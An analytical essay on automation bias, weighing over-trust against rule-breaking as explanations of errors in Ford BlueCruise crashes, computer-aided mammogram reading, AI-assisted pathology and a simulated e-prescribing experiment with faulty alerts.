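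The manual told drivers that they were responsible for watching the road and that the cruise control was not a crash avoidance system. It also warned that the car was less able to detect vehicles without tail lights at night. It did not say that, when the car was travelling above 65 mph, the cruise control would not slow for stationary vehicles. It said the emergency braking could detect stationary vehicles at any speed up to the car's maximum, though darkness could make it less effective. The NTSB called this "somewhat conflicting information". An owner who studied the manual could have been more confident about how the car would handle stationary vehicles than one who had never read it.

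Ford's instruction to watch the road covers every hazard, whether or not the manual lists it, so the manual's omissions would not matter for preventing crashes if drivers always obeyed. But how closely people watch depends partly on how likely they think a failure is. In terms of the earlier formula, a driver who greatly underestimates *p*, the probability that the aid has failed, will skip checks that are worth making, even if she weighs the trade-off sensibly. Ford told drivers to supervise BlueCruise but not when supervision would matter most. At highway speed at night, the system was unlikely to respond to a stationary car at all, and drivers had no good way to find this out beforehand.

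The manual's rule was to keep watching the road, but anyone who used BlueCruise for long could learn that a quick look every few seconds was enough to prevent alerts. Drivers encounter the alerts on every trip but may read the manual only once, if at all. The NTSB similarly notes that drivers revise their understanding of a system as they use it and may stop paying attention in situations it has handled before. This over-trust explanation could apply even to drivers who began with an accurate understanding of the system.

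Some evidence suggests that owners of partly automated cars over-trust them. The NTSB cites an IIHS survey of owners of such cars from three manufacturers. Between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their systems as fully self-driving, and those who were more comfortable reported doing more things unrelated to driving. The survey supports over-trust as an explanation for drivers in general, but it provides little evidence about the two drivers in these crashes, whose views nobody had recorded.

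### The findings and Ford's reply

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which it attributed to over-reliance and disengagement from driving. It cited as a contributing factor the inability of Ford's system, including the emergency braking, to detect and respond to the Honda. For the Philadelphia crash, it listed the driver's impairment first, followed by her distraction from "overreliance on and misuse of" BlueCruise. It said her speed and Ford's "inadequate integration" of its speed control with BlueCruise also contributed.

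That last criticism refers to a feature that adjusts the cruising speed to the posted limit. Drivers could use BlueCruise with this feature off, or set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. Ford also let them drive hands-free through work zones and switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, although neither of these drivers had switched it off. The NTSB did credit Ford with restricting hands-free driving to suitable roads and using a camera, two measures it had wanted from other carmakers after Williston.

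KVIA reported that Ford replied by noting that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* quotes Ford as saying that the systems "do not replace the driver's attention, judgment, and need to control the vehicle". Both statements are compatible with the NTSB's findings if a defect means a part that did not work as designed. The attention timer restarted after a 0.2-second glance because Ford designed it that way, and the NTSB objected to that design.

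Ford also said, according to ArcaMax, that the functioning of the emergency braking and the speed control was not found to be a factor in either crash. That is harder to defend, because the NTSB named the emergency braking as a contributing factor in San Antonio and Ford's integration of the speed control as one in Philadelphia. Ford may have meant only that neither system had malfunctioned.

### Recommendations and first responses

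The NTSB issued six new recommendations in March 2026. It asked Ford to change the monitoring in its new vehicles so that repeated short glances away also trigger an alert and looking at a phone does not register as watching the road. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to limit speeding. It asked NHTSA to require similar monitoring in all new cars with partial automation, and the Department of Transportation to write guidelines for designing these systems.

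Euro NCAP, a European safety-testing programme, already has a stricter standard for monitoring drivers. To earn its top ratings, a car must alert drivers who look away for three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds in any thirty. Drivers have to look at the road for two seconds to restart the count, and none of the San Antonio driver's last three glances at the road would have been long enough. Stricter monitoring could help whether drivers over-trust the car or just disregard the manual, because it does not depend on what they believe. It would do less for someone as drunk as the Philadelphia driver. The NTSB repeated an earlier request that all new cars be able to detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving. Congress had required a rule on such technology by November 2024, but NHTSA missed the deadline.

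Two further recommendations concern evidence. No federal rule requires carmakers to record whether partial automation was on or what alerts it gave. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 incidents involving partial automation to NHTSA, while Tesla reported 2,439. The NTSB attributes much of the difference to Tesla's ability to detect crashes remotely and thinks such crashes are probably under-reported. These figures therefore cannot show how often drivers using BlueCruise crash, or whether inattention like that in San Antonio is common among BlueCruise drivers who do not crash.

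Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", the journalist David Shepardson reported. NHTSA said it would review them and that it had three investigations into BlueCruise pending. Ford also said that drivers must have emergency braking on to use BlueCruise version 1.4 or later, according to ArcaMax. This requirement would have made no difference in these crashes, since emergency braking was on in both cars. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the updated version would not have prevented the crashes, Shepardson reported, but this is not among the formal findings.

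## Mammogram readers and computer prompts

A driver has a few seconds to notice a hazard that her car has missed, whereas a specialist checking a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, can go back over it. Breast-screening programmes call these specialists readers. They are radiologists, or radiographers and other clinicians with special training. Readers decide whether to recall each woman for further tests, and they miss some cancers that are visible on the film.

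Computer-aided detection, or CAD, is software meant to prevent such misses. It analyses a digitised mammogram and puts marks called prompts on suspicious areas. The US Food and Drug Administration approved an early system, R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000, in June 1998 and described its purpose as calling attention to suspicious parts of the image (FDA, 1998). The reader still has to decide whether a prompted area looks like cancer. In early evaluations the software prompted around 90% of cancers, but it also averaged about two prompts per case, many of them false.

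### The instructions to readers

The manufacturer intended readers to examine the mammogram unaided first. Hologic, which later sold the product, stated in a manual that the prompts were for use "after the initial reading has been completed". According to Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues in *Computer Aided Detection*, the original label also warned users against dismissing a suspicious finding just because the device had not marked it.

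Together, these rules should make the software harmless, because a reader who finishes her own reading first and never withdraws a recall for lack of a prompt can only add recalls. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, quote the label as making much the same claim, that the potential for missed lesions "is not increased" when readers use the device as labelled. If so, the software can cause a reader to miss a cancer only if she breaks the instructions.

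Much of the evidence comes from a British trial by Taylor and colleagues (2004). Fifty readers each examined 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with prompts and once without. The researchers told the readers to look at the films as usual before looking at the prompts, explained how often prompts appear, and showed examples of cases that the software tends to prompt wrongly.

It is less clear what readers were told about missing prompts. *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) reports that the procedure forbade readers to change a decision from "recall" to "no recall" after seeing the prompts. But *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes the instructions without mentioning this rule. The researchers also could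 not check whether readers looked at the films first, because readers marked their findings on a printout that already showed the prompts and recorded only a final decision.

### Cancers that the software missed

Alberdi, Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini, who study the reliability of computer systems, worked with their colleague Peter Ayton, a psychologist, to estimate how often a reader misses a cancer that the software has also missed. The trial included only about 16 such cancers, so they assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had given no prompt for 9 of these cancers and had prompted only the wrong areas for another 11.

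Twenty readers from the trial examined the new cases with prompts, under the same instructions as before. They found so few of the cancers that the researchers showed the same films to 19 other readers without prompts. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions in each group.

| Type of case | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, prompted in the right place (10) | 81 | 90 |
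| Cancer, prompted only in the wrong place (11) | 53 | 66 |
| Cancer, no prompt (9) | 21 | 46 |
| Normal, prompted (12) | 92 | 87 |
| Normal, no prompt (18) | 94 | 88 |

Six experienced readers later reviewed the cancers, knowing where each one was. Alberdi and colleagues excluded six cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram, partly based on this review. Readers with prompts had recalled 61% of the remaining cancers, compared with 73% for readers without them. For cancers with no prompt, the figures were 33% and 54%, but only five such cancers remained.

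Readers with prompts seem to have been stricter about recalling every kind of case. They recalled fewer normal cases, and with the six invisible cancers left out, their odds of recalling a case were roughly 40% to 60% lower than the other group's in every category. It looks as if they took the absence of a prompt as an all-clear, but that would not explain why they also recalled fewer of the cancers that the software marked correctly, where prompts should have helped or at least done no harm. The difference for those cancers was not significant.

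The software may have made the readers with prompts stricter, or they may have been stricter to begin with. The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The recalls of two apparently invisible cancers also suggest a general difference in strictness. Six readers without prompts recalled one and four recalled the other, presumably because of something else on the film, while nobody with prompts recalled either.

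The original trial avoids this problem because each reader saw every case with and without prompts. Taylor and colleagues had found no significant effect of prompts on average. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) examines the decisions that readers changed between the two sessions. For cancers that the software prompted correctly, the decision was better with the software 147 times and worse 113 times. For cancers that the software missed, it was better 73 times and worse 89 times. Whether the software was right therefore made a modest difference to readers' decisions.

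Error rates changed most clearly for normal cases without any prompt. When readers used the software, the share of these cases they wrongly recalled fell by about six percentage points. The absence of prompts, which was correct in these cases, may have reassured them.

Taplin and colleagues (2006) had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD. With CAD, the radiologists were less likely to identify visible cancers that had no prompt.

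### Which readers gained and which lost

Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the British trial to find out whether prompts affected some readers differently from others. They scored each reader's ability without prompts as

ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

where sensitivity is the proportion of cancers she recalled and specificity is the proportion of normal cases she did not recall. Someone who recalls cases at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. They measured the difficulty of each cancer by the proportion of readers who missed it without prompts.

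With prompts, the 44 readers with lower scores recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers. The six best readers recalled about 40% of the 15 difficult cancers without prompts, but their recall rate fell by 14.5 percentage points with prompts (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7).

The software correctly prompted 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones, where readers most needed help. The weaker readers missed most of the difficult cancers anyway, so the best readers had more correct detections to lose.

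The finding about the best readers is tentative because it rests on about 90 decisions and because Povyakalo and colleagues set the group boundaries after seeing where the effects appeared. They had also chosen the best readers by their results without prompts, so one would expect some decline the second time by chance alone. They argue that this is a minor problem because readers' ability scores were only weakly related to how many cancers they recalled. But the six best readers had found 40% of the difficult cancers, compared with 29% for the others, and some of that advantage may have been luck.

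### Eight ways to miss a cancer

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) used this research to argue that "complacency" and "over-reliance" can mislead as explanations. Someone who blames an error on complacency will probably recommend more training or a stricter procedure, which will not help if the error had another cause. Following Moray, they also argue that the terms imply the user is at fault when the problem may lie in the tool. This point adds to the objection that complacency is a folk model.

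They do not deny that complacency occurs, and they include it among several ways a tool could make people miss more. To see how these differ, suppose a reader is looking at a mammogram with a faint shadow that is a cancer, and the software has not marked the shadow with a prompt.

The reader may decide to recall the woman, then see that there is no prompt and change her mind. The procedure forbade this change, so it is the best case for the instruction explanation. It need not involve excessive trust, because a missing prompt is some evidence against cancer. The 2005 paper reports that observers saw readers use missing prompts in this way. One remedy is to make the reader record her decision before she sees the prompts and prevent her from withdrawing a recall afterwards. Alberdi and colleagues doubt that training her to ignore missing prompts would work, since these may influence her without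 her noticing. It might be better to teach her how much weight to give them.

She may also look at the prompts too early and then search the unprompted areas less carefully, which would break the rule to read the films first. But she could do this even with an accurate view of the software. Among the unprompted cases in each set of 60 in the British trial, one or two were cancers and 6 to 11 were normal. So between 8% and 25% of the unprompted cases were cancers, compared with about a third of all cases. Alberdi and colleagues call this "normative reliance", meaning that it is consistent with rational decision-making. Whether the reader is right to stop searching also depends on the harm caused by a missed cancer, which is very high. Software could withhold the prompts until she has marked her own findings, but this would add work and might make her search less thorough if she is short of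 time.

A change in her threshold for recall is the hardest of these for the instruction explanation to account for. Without the software, she would recall the woman to be on the safe side. Because she knows that prompts are coming, she instead provisionally decides against recall and waits to see them. No prompt appears, so her decision stands. She has read the films first and never changed a recall to no recall, so she has broken no rule. Nor does she necessarily trust the software too much. If prompts lead her to recall more women, she may have to be stricter about unprompted findings to keep the total manageable. She might then miss fewer cancers overall but miss some that she would have caught without the software. Telling her to follow the procedure would not help, because she already does. A better remedy would be to tune the software to detect the kinds of cancer that readers tend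 to miss.

Another possible cause is overload. The reader has to examine every prompt, and observers found that readers also wanted to work out why each one was there. This takes time and attention that she could have spent on the faint shadow. She may do worse even when the prompts are correct, without having trusted the software too much or disobeyed anyone. The remedy is to show fewer prompts, for example by leaving out those on features she has already marked.

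False prompts can also make her dismiss a correct one. Suppose the software does mark the shadow, but also makes several obviously false prompts around it. She looks at the marked area, as instructed, and decides this prompt is false too. Here she trusts the software too little, which also happens with medication alerts. More accurate prompts would help, and so might an explanation of why the software marked the area.

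Alberdi and colleagues use "complacency" only for a reader who hands responsibility to the software, often because she trusts it more than herself. If she leaves the search to the software, she breaks the rule to read the films first, so she is both over-trusting it and neglecting instructions. Training suits this problem better than it suits the others. Alberdi and colleagues also suggest adding fictitious cases with wrong prompts to the reader's normal work, to remind her that the software makes mistakes.

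Stronger warnings may also help. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports three experiments on how people respond when told about the software's faults. A mild statement had no effect, but a stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced over-reliance, even when targets were rarer. Similarly, Skitka found that ordering people to verify did little, while teaching them about the errors did more.

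A reader may also hand over responsibility to the software without trusting it. Psychologists have found that people often make less effort when they share a task, an effect called social loafing, and Alberdi and colleagues suggest that having a computer tool available could have the same effect. A reader who made less effort for this reason would be neglecting her duty to read the film fully. Changing her opinion of the software would not fix that, but making her record her own decision before seeing the prompts might.

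Finally, she may be so unsure about the shadow that she uses any evidence she has, even the absence of a prompt from software she distrusts. She would then be using a detection aid for diagnosis, which its designers did not intend. The obvious remedy is better evidence. In everyday screening, readers can consult earlier mammograms and medical records and often discuss cases with a colleague, but the trial gave them only the films and the prompts.

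This list is a good reason not to infer complacency from a missed cancer, but it does not establish what happened in the studies. Alberdi and colleagues call their main mechanisms conjectures, and no experiment had separated them. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) later analysed the individual features that readers had marked in the trial. Readers using the software were less likely to detect unprompted cancers or to consider them malignant. This is consistent with a shorter search, a change of mind or a stricter threshold. In 2005, the researchers had considered it plausible that readers paid less attention to cases without prompts, but had found no evidence of this.

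The argument that readers can make these errors without trusting the software is also weaker than it seems. In 2009, Alberdi and colleagues cited their 2004 paper for the claim that the errors could coexist with "reported mistrust", but the 2004 paper reports no trust ratings. The complaints observers recorded in the trial were mostly about false prompts, and a reader who distrusts the prompts that appear can still be very confident in the software when none appears.

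Readers in the 2004 study may well have over-trusted the software. It missed two-thirds of the cancers in the new set, compared with about 30% in the trial, and the researchers deliberately did not tell the readers about the difference. Of the ten who answered a questionnaire afterwards, five said the prompts were more useful than before. If readers expected the software to perform as it had in the trial, they trusted it more than its performance on these cases warranted. But that expectation was reasonable, because it was based on experience, and the experimenters had made it wrong by changing the set of cases.

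### Wrong suggestions from a simulated AI

Newer mammography software often does more than mark suspicious areas, and readers may see its output while they read. An Innolitics summary describes MammoScreen 4, for example, as a concurrent reader that also scores how suspicious each finding is. The old rule that readers finish an unaided reading first does not apply to software used this way.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested how radiologists respond when such advice is wrong. Inside Precision Medicine described the experiment as the first to examine directly how AI affects mammogram reading by radiologists at every level. Twenty-seven radiologists assessed 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on a standard scale of suspicion. They believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had prepared them. The suggestions were wrong for 12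 of the last 40 mammograms.

| Radiologists | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The more experienced radiologists were misled somewhat less often, which is consistent with people deferring more when they are less sure of themselves. But even the very experienced ones misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

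These figures compare accuracy under wrong suggestions with accuracy under correct ones, not with unaided reading. Correct suggestions may have raised accuracy above its usual level, so the figures do not measure how much the wrong suggestions lowered it. The results also do not establish over-trust as the cause, since ordinary deference could explain them, as it could the pathologists' errors described earlier.

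The simulated AI was also wrong unusually often, on 30% of the last 40 mammograms. If it had been wrong on 5% and the very experienced radiologists had responded in the same way, their overall accuracy would have been about 80%, only slightly below their accuracy when its suggestions were correct. But people have more reason to follow an AI that is rarely wrong, so the radiologists might have caught a smaller share of its errors.

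### Real AI in pathology and screening

That pathology experiment, in which experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells, used a real AI system that the researchers had trained on one set of breast cancer images. The system was very accurate on about half of the experiment's images but made substantial errors on the rest. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to examine how much weight the experts gave to the system's advice.

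In their final estimates, the experts on average gave the AI nearly as much weight as their own earlier estimates, and they gave it more weight under time pressure. Experts with more experience relied on it less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. Those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more, perhaps because they felt surer when it agreed with them.

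Rosbach and colleagues interpret the weight experts gave the AI as anchoring, a tendency to stay too close to a figure they have seen. But they also cite research suggesting that giving equal weight to well-intentioned, independent advice is generally rational. By that standard, the experts' average use of the AI was about right, even though it led them into some errors. This supports Alberdi and colleagues' point that people can make such errors while using advice sensibly.

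The AI may not have caused some of the errors. Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias when an expert's first, unaided estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold and the assisted estimate, made at least two weeks later, was on the wrong side, as was the AI's. An estimate close to the threshold could have crossed it by chance, and the experiment had no second unaided session to measure how often that happens. In the British mammography trial, readers changed about 28% of their decisions between the two sessions, and Alberdi and colleagues could not rule out random variation as the reason.

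MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, compared AI-supported reading of breast screening mammograms with standard reading by two people. Its main results, published in 2025 and 2026, were favourable. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives these figures for the trial's roughly 106,000 participants.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
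| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also reduced the reading workload by 44%. Older CAD performed much worse in everyday use. Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied more than 200,000 women at 43 screening centres in the United States and found that CAD led to more recalls and biopsies but barely improved detection.

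If readers had often dismissed visible cancers because the AI did not flag them, many would probably have appeared later as interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. There were slightly fewer interval cancers with AI, although the confidence interval ranged from 35% fewer to 18% more. Errors caused by relying on the AI therefore do not seem to have outweighed its benefits.

Such errors may still have occurred. The trial compared two ways of running a screening programme, and its overall figures do not show what readers did when the AI missed a cancer. In the British trial, the average effect was close to zero even though there was both help and harm. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weaker designs, which do not establish how large the effect is or how long it lasts. To measure this harm in screening, researchers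 would need to identify the cancers that the AI missed and compare how often readers found them with and without its output.

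## Electronic prescribing with faulty decision support

Researchers who study prescribing can compare errors with checking more directly than those who study drivers or mammogram readers. When software misses a dangerous drug combination, a doctor can usually find it by opening a drug reference, and a computer can log whether she did, whereas a radiologist who gets no prompt on a mammogram still has to judge a faint shadow for herself.

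*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports the main experiment of this kind, which David Lyell, Farah Magrabi, Enrico Coiera and others ran in Australia. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera later returned to the data twice, first to examine how much mental effort the participants had made and then what they had checked.

### The task and the instructions

The participants were 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each completed nine written cases on a simulated prescribing system. Each case gave a brief patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe, exactly one of which was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated the danger as potentially lethal in one case, serious in five and significant in three.

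In three of each student's cases, the software did no checking, and the student knew this. In another three, it worked correctly, showing an alert only when the student entered the dangerous medicine. In the other three, it gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false alert for a safe one.

The researchers also varied how demanding the cases were. Six were short, with three medicines and three other facts, such as a symptom or an allergy. Three were long, with eight medicines and nine other facts. In three of the short cases, a second task appeared while students were reading drug information, and they had to calculate a dose before continuing.

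Students could open the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard drug reference, at any point while prescribing, and every alert gave direct access to the relevant entry.

The researchers described the system as still in development. They told students that "Initial testing has shown that alerts are highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect", and that they "should always double check with the inbuilt drug information reference" and rely on the reference if the two disagreed. The researchers also asked them to treat each case as a real patient, take all due care and leave out any medicine they believed to be an error. They did not tell students what types of error the software checked for.

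In an invented case with the same structure, a student is asked to prescribe clarithromycin, simvastatin and paracetamol for a patient with pneumonia, a fever and a penicillin allergy. The faulty software shows no alert for clarithromycin and simvastatin, the dangerous pair from the earlier example of the hospital doctor. If the student prescribes both, she makes an omission error.

When she enters the paracetamol, an alert wrongly warns that it interacts with clarithromycin. She can remove the paracetamol, which would be a commission error, or override the alert and give a reason. Checking the reference entries for clarithromycin and paracetamol would reveal both of the software's mistakes.

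### Errors with and without the software

The table gives the percentage of cases in which students made each error.

| Error | Type of case | No software | Correct software | Faulty software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: prescribed the dangerous medicine | Short | 45.8 | 7.5 | 79.2 |
| | Short, interrupted | 54.8 | 8.2 | 79.3 |
| | Long | 48.3 | 9.2 | 75.0 |
| | All | 49.1 | 8.3 | 77.8 |
| Commission: withheld a safe medicine | Short | 3.3 | 4.2 | 69.2 |
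| | Short, interrupted | 6.0 | 1.0 | 59.5 |
| | Long | 12.5 | 10.0 | 64.2 |
| | All | 7.4 | 5.3 | 64.3 |

Without software, students missed about half of the dangerous medicines. Correct alerts reduced this share to 8%, while faulty software raised it to 78%. Students withheld the safe medicine in nearly two-thirds of the cases with a false alert, compared with 7% of cases without software.

The software was wrong in half of the cases where it was on. Students still missed slightly fewer dangerous medicines with it (44%, counting correct and faulty cases together) than without it, but they withheld a safe medicine in 36% of those cases. Software that failed less often would make both errors less common, unless its accuracy made students rely on it more.

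Neither long cases nor interruptions made automation bias worse, although the researchers had expected both to. They suggest the long cases may not have been sufficiently harder than the short ones, since students without software missed about half of the dangerous medicines in both. Partly completed orders also stayed on the screen during an interruption, which made the work easy to resume. The interruption result comes from a selected group, because the interrupting task appeared only when a student was reading drug information, and the researchers excluded cases in which it never appeared.

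Students also overrode correct alerts in 8% of cases, as working doctors often do. They commonly explained that the patient usually took the medicine or needed it for a particular condition. Those who overrode false alerts often referred to the drug reference, so at least some students could use it to find the software's mistakes.

These error rates are a poor guide to those in hospitals. The students had little prescribing experience, only seven had any training in electronic systems, and no patient could come to harm. More than half rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on medication safety, cites research that people are less prone to automation bias when they are confident in their own decisions, so experienced doctors might do better. On the other hand, every case contained a dangerous medicine. Such cases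 are presumably much less common on a ward, and people tend to miss problems more often when they are rare.

### What the students checked

In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used a log of which reference entries each student opened and for how long. They excluded the interrupted cases, which left two cases per student for each kind of software.

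For an omission error, the decisive entry was the one for the dangerous medicine. For a commission error, it was the one for the safe medicine that had triggered the false alert.

| Situation | Cases in which students opened the decisive entry | Errors if they opened it | Errors if they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medicine, no software | 113 of 240 | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Dangerous medicine, correct alert | 106 of 240 | 7.5% | 9.0% |
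| Dangerous medicine, faulty software gave no alert | 37 of 240 | 45.9% | 82.8% |
| Safe medicine, false alert | 111 of 227 | 45.9% | 82.8% |

The last two rows have identical error rates by coincidence.

Students made most errors without checking the relevant medicine. With faulty software, they prescribed the dangerous medicine 185 times, and in 168 of those cases (91%) they had not opened the entry that could have exposed the mistake. They had also not opened the relevant entry in 96 of the 147 commission errors (65%).

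Many students checked some medicines but not others. They opened the entry for the medicine with the false alert in about half of the cases, but opened the entry for the medicine the software had missed in only 15%. The alert drew their attention to one medicine and made its entry easy to open, but the other medicine had no such cue.

The wording of the instruction may have contributed to this. The researchers warned that *alerts* had occasionally been incorrect and that students should "therefore" double check. Some students could have taken this to mean that they should check the alerts they received, not look for problems that had produced no alert. Skitka's order to verify an aid's directives similarly did not cover problems the aid missed, and it left omission errors unchanged.

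Reading time is another measure of partial checking. In cases where students opened at least one reference entry, those who missed the dangerous medicine spent an average of 24.7% of their time on the reference, compared with 28.4% for those who caught it. With faulty software, those who withheld the safe medicine spent 23.6% of their time on the reference, compared with 29.7% for those who prescribed it.

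Lyell and colleagues infer that checking varies in degree and that more checking can prevent errors. However, the differences are small, and timing data were missing or unusable for about a fifth of these cases. Finding the problem may also have caused the extra reading, since a student who sees that the reference contradicts the software has a reason to keep reading.

Some students opened the entry they needed and still made an error. They did so in 17 of the 37 cases where they checked the medicine the software had failed to flag, and in 51 of the 111 where they checked the one with the false alert. Lyell and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it with similar errors that Manzey's group found.

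That comparison is weak for the omission errors. Students who opened the decisive entry missed the danger 35% of the time without software and 46% of the time with faulty software. This difference could easily be chance, because there were only 37 such cases with faulty software. The researchers had made sure that the entries contained clear and sufficient information, but many students apparently failed to find it or apply it to the patient, with or without software.

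The false alerts are better evidence that the software caused errors even when students checked. Students withheld the safe medicine about 8% of the time in comparable cases without the software, but 46% of the time when they had opened its entry after a false alert. They may have skimmed the entry, or understood it and believed the alert anyway, which would be strong automation bias. They may also have thought it less serious to leave out a safe medicine than to prescribe a dangerous one. The log recorded only what they opened and for how long, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

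### Errors with less mental effort

According to the overload hypothesis, people rely on automation because their task demands more mental effort than they can spare. Lyell and colleagues tested this in their 2018 analysis by measuring cognitive load, the mental effort a task takes. Students found the long cases more demanding. But those who made omission errors had significantly lower cognitive load than those who did not, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Cognitive load did not differ between students who made commission errors and those who did not.

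Lyell and colleagues interpret the lower load as a sign that these students put less thought into the task. This interpretation fits the cognitive-heuristic account, in which people rely on an aid to save effort even when they could manage more. It also fits the suggestion by Manzey's group that people stop fully processing the information they look at.

The lower load could also result from missing the danger. A student who notices that two drugs interact has to work out which one to leave out, while a student who misses the interaction can move on. This would also explain why the researchers found no difference in load for commission errors, since every student who saw a false alert had to decide what to do about it.

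Evidence from another clinical task suggests that low effort also occurs in people who are not making a mistake. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study in which Ong and colleagues had clinicians work through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. With the AI, clinicians rated the work as less mentally demanding and became more confident, including when they changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

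### Over-trust or a broken instruction

As the over-trust explanation predicts, students checked less when they had the software and made both omission and commission errors. But the researchers report no measure of how much students trusted the software, although they gave the students questionnaires before and after the task. Someone who didn't particularly trust the software but wanted to finish quickly would probably behave the same way.

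Some over-trust is likely, because the researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate and then made the software fail in half of the cases where it was on. Students who believed this claim trusted the software more than its performance warranted, at least at first. The experimenters created this mismatch, as in the mammography study where the software was less accurate than readers had reason to expect.

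The design of the cases is another possible cause. Each contained exactly one dangerous medicine, so a student who had worked through several might have come to expect one problem per case. She might then have mistaken a false alert for that problem and stopped looking. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of checking on the two kinds of error, because when the software was faulty, students could always make both in the same case.

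This might help to explain a difference among students who did not open the decisive entry. They missed the dangerous medicine 57.5% of the time without software and 82.8% of the time when faulty software gave no alert. Less use of the reference cannot explain the difference, since none of these students opened the entry. Students with faulty software seem to have relied less on what they already knew about the drugs, either because they thought they had found the problem or because the lack of an alert reassured them. But the two groups may also have differed, as some students without software may have skipped the entry because they had already recognised the danger.

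Students who failed to check also broke a standing instruction to "always double check", at least if it covered medicines without an alert. Obeying it might have prevented nearly all of the *additional* omission errors that the faulty software caused. If every student with faulty software had opened the decisive entry and done as well as those who did open it, the share of dangerous medicines they missed would have fallen from 77% to 46%, about the same as the 47% they missed without any software.

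For false alerts, the same calculation lowers the error rate only from 65% to 46%, far above the 8% without software. Both estimated error rates are probably too low, because the students who opened an entry may have been more careful than the rest or already suspected a problem.

The instruction explanation accounts less well for why students broke the rule. The same students opened the decisive entry in 47% of cases without software, but in only 15% of cases when faulty software gave no alert, although the researchers had directed them to the reference in both situations. If students disobeyed mainly because they were careless about rules, disobedience should have been about equally common in both. Having the software on made students less likely to comply, possibly because of trust, a wish to save effort or the distraction of the false alert.

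Eleven of the 120 students do seem to have simply ignored the instruction. They never opened the reference in any of the analysed cases, even when the software was off, and they accounted for about a quarter of all the cases in which students consulted no entry.

The students had no time limit and no other patients to look after, so they could comply more easily than most doctors. Lyell and colleagues later wrote that it is "impractical and undesirable to verify all prescriptions", although this is close to what they had asked of the students. They recommend checking when a doctor suspects a problem or is prescribing an unfamiliar medicine. This is more realistic, but it would not help when a doctor most needs the software to be right, which is when she is unaware of a danger in a medicine she knows well.

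Walsh (2019) comments on the experiment in *What happens when the robot makes a mistake*. He writes that clinicians may complain of "mixed messages" when they hear both that decision support will help them a great deal and that they cannot rely on it completely. Walsh works for the publisher of a decision-support product, so he has an interest in how people describe such tools, but his point applies to these students. The researchers told them in consecutive sentences that the alerts were highly accurate and that they should always check the alerts.

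### Evidence from other doctors and other tasks

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and other fields. They combined results from some of these studies and estimated that wrong advice from clinical decision support increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so if doctors made the wrong decision 20% of the time without advice, for example, they would do so about 25% of the time with wrong advice.

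The effect in the Australian experiment was considerably larger. Faulty software increased the risk of an omission error by 58% in relative terms and made commission errors almost nine times as common. The students' inexperience may partly explain this. The measure may also have contributed, since students without software rarely withheld a safe medicine, which left more room for false alerts to increase commission errors.

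In their review, Goddard and colleagues found that trust influenced automation bias, as did users' confidence, task experience, workload and time pressure. Making users accountable, training them and presenting information instead of a recommendation all appeared to reduce the bias. The review gives the over-trust explanation some support that the Australian experiment cannot provide, but trust was only one of several influences.

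Goddard also ran a prescribing experiment with general practitioners. The doctors chose a medicine for each hypothetical patient, then saw simulated advice and could change their answer. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) reports that they changed a correct prescription to a wrong one in 5.2% of all cases. That figure is not directly comparable with the students' error rates, because the total includes cases that could not produce this kind of error, either because the advice was right or because the doctor's first answer was already wrong.

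The design may also have protected the doctors, because they had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice and so could not leave the first decision to the software. Alberdi and colleagues recommended a similar safeguard for mammogram readers. Doctors who switched to a wrong answer had already made their own judgement, so a failure to think about the case beforehand cannot fully explain these errors.

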